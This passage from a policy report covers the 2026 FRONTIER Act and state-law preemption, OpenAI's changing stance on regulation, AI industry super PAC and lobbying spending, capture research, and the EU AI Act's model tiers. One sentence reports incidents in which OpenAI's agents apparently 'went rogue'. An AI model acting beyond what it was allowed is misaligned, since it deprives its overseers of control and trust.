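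A company that only wanted uniform rules had good reason to accept this offer. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called it "a productive step forward" and found many of its provisions worth supporting, but did not endorse the whole draft.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Many software companies risked little by supporting it, since the heavy duties would have fallen on a few firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Other industry groups, unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and the Democrats leading a House commission on AI said it could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

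Critics of the draft objected most to the powers states would lose. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the provision in court to strike down state measures. For example, a company could argue that a rule about a chatbot's behaviour is really a rule about how its developer trained it.

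The sponsors split the draft into smaller bills. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California also uses. Their duties vary with their size and include publishing risk frameworks, undergoing independent audits and reporting incidents.

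Section 9(b) narrows the preemption to three subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. They could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, set conditions for their own purchases and enforce laws that apply to everyone. Under these terms Utah could require a chatbot developer to publish a child protection plan, but probably not the general safety plan that was central to HB 286.

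The exception for laws that apply to everyone would normally cover ordinary negligence law, so a developer would probably get no protection from lawsuits by people injured by its models. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked for liability protection as part of preemption. The FRONTIER Act offered much less than the company had originally wanted, and attached binding duties.

### What a patchwork costs

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that roughly $561 billion of this would be additional tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

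About 94% of the saving depends on how much state laws slow the adoption of AI and how much adoption raises taxable income. CCIA supplied its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If preemption produced only half the extra revenue, the total saving would fall to about $320 billion. The estimate measures the effect on the federal budget, not companies' compliance costs or the harm that state laws prevent.

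The $600 billion figure also concerns state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act would preempt only three kinds of duty on AI developers. So the bill's supporters can't reasonably credit it with the whole amount.

The number of state bills is also a poor measure of the burden. OpenAI complained in March 2025 of 781 proposed AI bills. CCIA counted 1,134 introduced that year, but states enacted only 131, or about 12%. Few of those laws concern the development of frontier models, and the main state laws on it have similar requirements. In July 2026 Lehane himself praised California, New York and Illinois for converging on a common approach.

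At a December panel described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Schruers pointed out that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it. He added that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

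These burdens are real, but the FRONTIER Act would do little to reduce them. Age checks fall under child safety and privacy law, which the bill mostly leaves to the states. Small businesses that build on other companies' models would still have to follow state rules on using AI, and they are already exempt from the heaviest duties on frontier developers. A much broader override could solve these problems, but it would also cancel the consumer protections that so many state officials were defending when they opposed the moratorium.

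Fiefia answered the cost argument by saying that states had acted because Congress had not. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wanted states to keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. A company could then follow one demanding standard, and courts would set aside a state rule only if it directly conflicted with federal law.

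Butler's suggestion would give companies much of the uniformity they say they want without weakening their duties. Schruers said at the same event that the industry's goal was harmonisation, not preemption for its own sake. If so, companies should be willing to discuss a federal law based on the strictest state law.

### The midterms and the move to a floor

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September that the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and that the House could vote in December on a single bill combining it with the other parts of the draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only two actions, the bill's introduction and its referral to committees, both on 23 July.

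The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would replace the bill's ceiling on state protections with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal standard.

Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as the June draft did, and a state later required reports within 72 hours. Section 9(b) as introduced would probably block the state law, but a federal floor would let it stand. A floor would be harder to apply to a state law that required faster reports but gave auditors less access. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause, and companies would have reason to fight over that choice in court.

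By early December Trahan had not published the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

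If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. None of the three December panellists expected a comprehensive law soon. Fiefia and Butler doubted that one would pass within a year, and Schruers expected some progress but questioned how much it would cover.

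Delay suits companies less than it did in 2025, because state laws are now in force or about to take effect. The elections also gave Democrats a majority of governorships and full control of six more states, which makes further state rules more likely. Companies that want a federal limit on state rules may therefore have to make more concessions to get it. In 2025 they sought a limit that came with no federal duties. The June 2026 draft required audits twice a year, but that was not enough for many Democrats.

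CCIA has a particular reason to dislike the floor because it would leave companies facing the differences between states that Schruers complains about. His association was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, when it still contained a ceiling.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI changed its position more visibly than any other large developer. In May 2023 Altman suggested to senators that the government combine "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold (The Washington Times, 2023). He also proposed a new federal agency to issue the licences. Regulatory capture theory predicts that a leading firm will want this kind of rule. OpenAI was also well placed to comply, since it had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, according to Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023).

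In May 2025, two months after OpenAI proposed its voluntary federal partnership, Altman asked senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" and warned that China was close behind. Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that he hardly mentioned safety, which he had brought up dozens of times two years earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of the state's own rules.

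OpenAI returned to supporting binding rules in 2026. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed a federal framework based on the state frontier laws. In his July post, Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that Congress can later adopt. He wanted independent audits and incident reporting, but warned against "policy creep" and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

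On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane wrote that states should fill the gap in the meantime and that harmonising their laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported. But *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had lobbied against that bill in 2025.

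One possible reason for the change is that OpenAI feared what its models could do. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the September call to concern that AI could speed up its own development and to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. These concerns may explain the urgency in September, but the Hugging Face attack can't explain the whole change because OpenAI had proposed its federal framework in June, before the attack.

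The failure of the alternatives probably mattered more at first. In March 2025 OpenAI could still hope that the US would adopt no binding rules for frontier AI. By June 2026 the Senate had rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, and California and New York had enacted laws that OpenAI would have to obey whatever Congress did. A federal law modelled on them would add few new duties and might prevent further ones. A company that only wanted to limit its costs could therefore have opposed binding rules in 2025 and supported them in 2026.

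OpenAI may also want competitors to take on burdens it has already accepted. It said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing power and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that similar legal requirements could create a "moat" against newer developers, though he thought the protections might be needed anyway. Lehane's proposal would do little to hold back small companies, since it would exempt them and avoid restricting open-weight models. It could still slow OpenAI's closest rivals, which would help OpenAI whether it wanted an advantage over them or only feared falling behind if it alone was careful.

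Supporting stricter rules could also reassure regulators and investors after the attack. OpenAI asked for a law before Congress adjourned. Lehane justified the timing by the speed of AI progress, but it had a further advantage because the FRONTIER Act still contained a ceiling on state rules in September, and a Congress with more Democrats would probably be less willing to override the states.

OpenAI's response to Trahan's new version would help show which motive is stronger. If OpenAI mainly wants its rivals to take the same precautions, it should be able to support a strong federal minimum that states can exceed. If it mainly wants to stop states from adding duties, it will ask her to restore the limit on what states can require.

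## Lobbying and election spending by AI firms

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million in 2026 to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules for AI. In September, the month OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, he backed out of giving another $25 million, Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported. His withdrawal followed strong objections from OpenAI employees after the group helped defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

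Political donations cost more than speeches, but they often come from someone other than the company. Brockman gave his own money, and a firm's executives, staff and investors can fund opposite sides of the same election.

### How money reaches an election

A super PAC is a political action committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. The Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision made this possible, as the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) explained. A super PAC reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and cannot coordinate its advertising with the campaigns it supports.

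A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that can campaign on policy without publishing its donors' names. It can also support candidates, as long as this is not its primary activity. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that people usually take this limit to mean less than half of the nonprofit's spending. The nonprofit can also give what critics call dark money to a super PAC, which then names the nonprofit as its donor but not the nonprofit's own donors.

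Federal law bars government contractors from making political contributions, but their executives and employees can, as individuals, donate limited amounts directly to a candidate, whose campaign can spend the money however it likes. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees had made 162 worth more than $300,000. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* calculated these sums from FEC data.

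Companies can also set up an ordinary PAC, which collects voluntary contributions from employees and passes them to candidates. Anthropic formed one in April 2026. Each employee can give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### Who paid for each network

Leading the Future is a super PAC that started in 2025 and works through two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. By June 2026 it had $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna, and $100 million tied to Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that fought SB 1047. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also donated (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025).

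Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms and that the Brockmans give in a personal capacity. The separation is incomplete, because OpenAI's global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving the group and Andreessen Horowitz owns a large stake in OpenAI. But Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in many start-ups that would prefer a single set of light rules, so its donations reflect its whole portfolio more than its stake in OpenAI.

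Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and prohibited it from spending the money on election advertising, though many news outlets reported that the money would be used that way. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on contributions by contractors. When Anthropic gave a second $20 million, it said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

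The restriction may have had less effect than it seems, because Anthropic's gift could allow more election spending without paying for any of it. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections and still keep politics below half of its total spending. The gift also made the network look stronger, which, according to Transformer, might attract other donors and reassure politicians who wanted to support regulation.

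Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Hindustan Times reported in *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* that Anthropic employees contributed another $2.15 million in one quarter.

Meta planned to use company money for state races, putting $45 million into its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a California committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The committees may have spent more or less than these amounts.

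| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic (for policy work only); Amodei; many undisclosed | Meta |
| Declared aim | One national framework instead of state rules | Stronger safeguards | AI-friendly state politicians |
| Races | Mostly Congress | Mostly Congress | State offices |
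| Size | At least $54 million spent | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | $65 million planned |

Meta's choice of state races is consistent with an interest in preventing laws like SB 1047, which threatened its open-weight models. Anthropic paid to promote policies that would bind it too, such as mandatory outside testing. This is some evidence that it believes in those policies, though $40 million is only about 0.004% of its valuation of close to $1 trillion.

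### Why published totals disagree

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. The center advocates limits on such spending. The total includes money for both Leading the Future and its opponents, so it does not measure the industry's support for lighter regulation.

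Some totals also mix pledges with payments. At one point in 2026, Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million, but it and its affiliates had disclosed only $50 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported $125 million in funding, based on FEC records. That figure is money received. If the group's spending was close to the $54 million minimum, it had spent less than half of that money by the election.

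Public First's finances are harder to check because so much of its money passed through the nonprofit. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's own figure on 30 June. Scripps News attributed half of the $80 million to Anthropic, but Anthropic appears to have made its second donation after June. If so, its share of the $80 million was closer to a quarter.

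Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. The Brockmans' figure is twice what they gave Leading the Future, so it must include money for other causes. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, far more than both AI networks combined. He owns an AI company but also has interests in cars, rockets and much else, so including his money would make the total almost meaningless as a measure of views on AI.

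### Which candidates the networks chose

Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte in his California primary on 2 June 2026, two days before he and Lori Trahan published a draft federal law that would have overridden state rules on AI development. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that the group praised "proven legislative champions".

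Public First Action ran ads for Marsha Blackburn, whose amendment removed the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill. One of its affiliated super PACs supported Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator who wants to keep AI chips out of China, according to Birnbaum in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls. These choices match the donors' and groups' public positions, which makes it less likely that those positions are only for show.

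Voters would have learned little about AI regulation from the advertisements. Leading the Future copied a method that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024, talking about whatever local voters cared about and leaving the industry out. Its first advertisement in Texas called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and mentioned only "promoting American technology investment" (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). An advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump's praise of her.

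Few of these advertisements asked voters to choose between AI policies, so a candidate's victory is weak evidence that voters agreed with the donors. The donors may not have needed that agreement, because a politician who knows who paid for the advertising may be more willing to listen to them or more wary of antagonizing them.

### The New York primary of Alex Bores

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that he would be the first candidate it tried to defeat. It argued that his RAISE Act was an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China. The act became law a month later, but defeating Bores could still keep him out of Congress and discourage other politicians from sponsoring similar bills.

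Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gave these figures for the main spending:

| Source of money | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and others | For Bores | $2.5 million |
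| AI company employees, directly to his campaign | For Bores | More than $450,000 |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

NDTV Profit put Public First's spending for Bores at $15 million, somewhat more than Transformer reported the day after the vote. By either figure, AI safety groups spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. But Lasher, who won, also had Bloomberg's money, so outside spending on the two sides was roughly equal.

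The attacks contained little about AI safety. One advertisement criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies technology to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* cited current and former Palantir employees who considered the advertisement highly deceptive, because the company had been much less involved with ICE when Bores worked there. The group behind the advertisement had a Palantir co-founder among its donors. The advertisement probably reflected what Manhattan Democrats disliked more than what the donors objected to in Bores.

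Lasher won on 23 June 2026 with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 34%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Hochul supported him, as did Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman for whom he had once worked. This support makes it hard to credit his victory to Leading the Future.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought at the time that they had, because Bores had been far behind the leading candidates before the group made him famous. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% when the group entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, while Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%. However, millions of dollars from AI safety groups also arrived in those months, and nobody can observe how Bores would have done without either side's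 money.

Leading the Future removed an opponent, but the winner, Lasher, was not an obvious ally of the industry. He supported a national moratorium on data centre construction and promised in his victory speech not to take cues from either of the "two big AI companies".

A better measure of its success would be how many politicians later decided not to sponsor an AI bill, but most such decisions leave no record. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, pursued a similar strategy in 2024, when it spent more than $40 million against Ohio senator Sherrod Brown. Brown lost that race but won a Senate seat again in 2026.

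### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit reported the figures, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and were already likely to win, so its higher win rate is not evidence that its advertising worked better.

The competitive races went badly for Leading the Future. Its Republican committee spent more than $500,000 on each of two House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. Its largest disappointment was the defeat of Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. The $4.8 million total in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* combines spending by the Republican committee and Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC. NDTV Profit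 counted $4.1 million, and the Daily Caller News Foundation counted more than $2 million from the Republican committee alone.

Public First also had several defeats, but it helped elect two politicians who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, to the House of Representatives. Wiener can defend California's law in Congress during the next debate over federal preemption.

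Democrats won across the country for many reasons, including AI, so Carson went too far in calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and many candidates campaigned against data centres. But legislators cannot work out from voters' concern about electricity bills or jobs how often a developer should have an audit.

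Donors cannot rely on the candidates they help. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who ended up supporting state AI rules that its funders opposed. The group can still benefit from access to the many members of Congress it backed. Because of the Senate's 60-vote requirement, it needs fewer allies to block or weaken a bill than the bill's supporters need to pass it.

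In the congressional races, the network that wanted more regulation apparently spent more than its main opponent. This contradicts a common view of AI politics. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in October that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

### Federal lobbying

Companies have spent much less on lobbying than the super PACs have spent on elections. The first-half figures below come from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which reported a Financial Times analysis of federal disclosures. The third-quarter figures come from company filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

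| Company | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each set their own records for lobbying spending in the third quarter. Nvidia spent $2.15 million and listed chip export controls among the subjects it lobbied on. Established technology companies still spend more. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

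The third-quarter filings from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic add up to $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the investigative newsroom of the watchdog group POGO, gave a combined total of about $7.5 million, up 61% from a year earlier. Infobae attributed the gap to the companies' accounting methods. Nvidia reported under a tax-code definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying law. This makes the companies hard to compare, but it does not explain how the same three filings could produce two totals, of which the lower is easier to verify.

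Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That total covers AI work for all clients, including Microsoft, Meta and Google, not just companies that specialise in AI.

Anthropic has supported more oversight than most of its competitors and spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, so high spending is not a sign of opposition to rules. Some of the spending has little to do with oversight rules. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its Pentagon dispute with lawmakers in the first quarter of 2026. In June the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, which gave the company an immediate commercial interest in the rules for releasing models.

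The third-quarter filings list subjects that include children's online safety, data centre electricity costs and, for OpenAI, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Competitors that want to coordinate on safety need such protection, so OpenAI probably wants it. Most entries reveal less about what a company wants. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautioned that the amount a company spent does not prove that it got the policies it wanted.

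### Research on industry influence

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. These outcomes differ from the capture Stigler described, in which regulation keeps newcomers out, and are closer to what critics accuse Leading the Future of wanting.

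When asked how the industry exerts influence, 15 of the 17 experts described agenda-setting, 13 described advocacy, 10 described influence over academic research, and 9 described the management of information. These counts do not measure how well each channel works. Even experts who know the policy world well may have to guess why a company acted or whether an official would have decided differently. The interviews also took place before the super PACs existed.

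*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea of information capture, which holds that companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. When a US agency considers a rule or asks for information, anyone can send it a comment. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 such requests related to AI and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

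Businesses supplied less of this evidence than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about 4 sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly 10. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, which suggests that companies may leave formal legal arguments to their associations. In their letters on SB 53, the associations also argued over definitions and deadlines in more detail than most companies did in public.

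Self-citation was common in every group, but 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of the self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that any risk of information capture through comments lies with a few organisations rather than with industry as a whole.

The study's results weaken the case that companies overwhelm regulators with citations, but companies can supply technical information without citing anything. A developer that describes its own safety tests may give an agency facts nobody else has, and the study would not count them because no source was cited. The study also did not examine how commenters used each citation or whether the agencies acted on it. Many of the agencies' requests for comment never led to a rule, so there was often no outcome to compare with what companies had asked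 for.

Influence is hard to detect even when there is an outcome. Alexander Love's earlier study of 854 federal rules, as described by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups and then rejected their proposals. Tran and colleagues also review other research, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. A company may also raise its most important objection in a meeting, as industry representatives reportedly did with Wiener's office over SB 53, and a study of written comments would miss it.

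## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union (EU) has about 450 million consumers but few companies that can train frontier models, so the strictest parts of its AI Act apply mostly to American firms. The EU has bargaining power because those firms want to sell in Europe, but it has less power over how they work because their main laboratories are abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a European code of practice in 2025 as a way of complying with the Act. By December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was reportedly preparing to investigate both companies.

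### Two tiers of duties

The Act's first tier covers anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU. For models that can generate language, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at 10^23 training operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Ten A100 chips could perform that many in about a year, so this tier includes companies far from the frontier. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that suppliers must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

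The second tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said only a handful of companies made such models.

The European Commission's *Article 51* explains that the Commission can add a model below the compute threshold to the stricter tier, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer above the threshold can ask to leave the tier by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's power to add models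 partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that a compute threshold could miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous.

Unlike California, the EU has no revenue test, so a start-up that trained a model above 10^25 operations would have the same basic duties as Google. However, most smaller developers never reach that threshold. The Act exempts free open-weight models below it from most documentation requirements, and it calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply.

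The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The ceiling is proportionally higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, it is 30% of turnover, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

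### What businesses wanted in 2020

The Commission consulted the public between February and June 2020, a year before it proposed the Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses the replies to compare businesses with other groups. Of the 1,216 replies, it leaves out 460 that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the remaining 505.

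Respondents to the questionnaire rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They also rated six possible legal requirements, including human oversight and record-keeping. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of answers and estimated a typical score for each group.

| Group | Concern about AI | Support for legal requirements |
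|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted less regulation than everyone else, but they still rated the requirements as important. Technology businesses seemed less worried about AI than other businesses, though the evidence for this was weak. Their support for legal requirements was 4.06, compared with 4.22 for other businesses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample included only 52 technology businesses, which could have been too few to detect a modest difference.

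Businesses and other groups disagreed more in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The estimated business score for legal requirements was about 4.4 in the country with the weakest sector and 4.1 in the one with the strongest. If leading firms had seen European rules as a way to burden weaker rivals, one might have expected the score to be higher where the sector was stronger. But the measure describes a country's whole AI sector, not each firm's position, so this is only slight evidence against that motive.

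The replies came more than two years before ChatGPT was released. They also don't show who businesses thought should carry out the requirements, since a company can call human oversight very important and still want its customers to provide it.

### The bargaining of 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal mainly regulated particular uses of AI, so ChatGPT's success made it urgent to decide how to divide duties between developers and their business customers. Google and Microsoft wanted the customers to carry them. Tallberg and colleagues cite a June 2023 report in Time magazine that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken the Act. Altman had suggested licensing to the US Senate a month before the report appeared.

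That June, the European Parliament backed duties for companies that make large general-purpose models. About 150 executives responded with an open letter warning that Europe would "miss the chance to rejoin the technological avantgarde", according to Tallberg and colleagues.

Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, also wanted the law to regulate uses of AI more than the underlying models, and they found more powerful allies. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped Mistral. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the underlying models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

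Mistral and Aleph Alpha were tiny compared with Google, but their governments could vote on EU laws. Member states can block a law if at least four of them, with more than 35% of the EU's population, oppose it. France, Germany and Italy had well over 35% between them, so they needed only one more state. This fits Stigler's point that small firms can have more influence in politics than in the market.

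In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, with the strictest reserved for the most advanced. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but few European companies risked falling into the stricter tier. Its compute threshold applied equally to companies of every nationality, though in practice most of the burden fell on American ones. The Act also let developers use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance.

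In a summary of their research for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold cite Mistral as an example of a company that partly captured EU rule-making. The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim, because France already wanted a domestic AI industry and might have taken the same position without Mistral's lobbying. Mistral's request would also have helped the American companies that wanted duties moved to their customers. In February 2024, less than three months after the agreement, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. The deal doesn't show that the two companies lobbied together, but it weakens the idea that only Europe benefited from helping a European developer.

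### Signing or refusing the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including model developers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter only to those in the stricter tier.

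The Code came out on 10 July 2025, and Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in the Commission's April list. None of the large developers had left, and neither list included DeepSeek.

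OpenAI said it signed as part of its commitment to providing capable and secure models to Europeans. Anthropic said the Code reflected principles of transparency and safety that it already supported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said before the company signed that it wanted to be supportive and welcomed the chance to work directly with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises model developers. Google signed with more reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe if they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

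Google and xAI had similar worries about copyright. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Meta's Joel Kaplan argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported Meta's complaint that the rules would stifle innovation.

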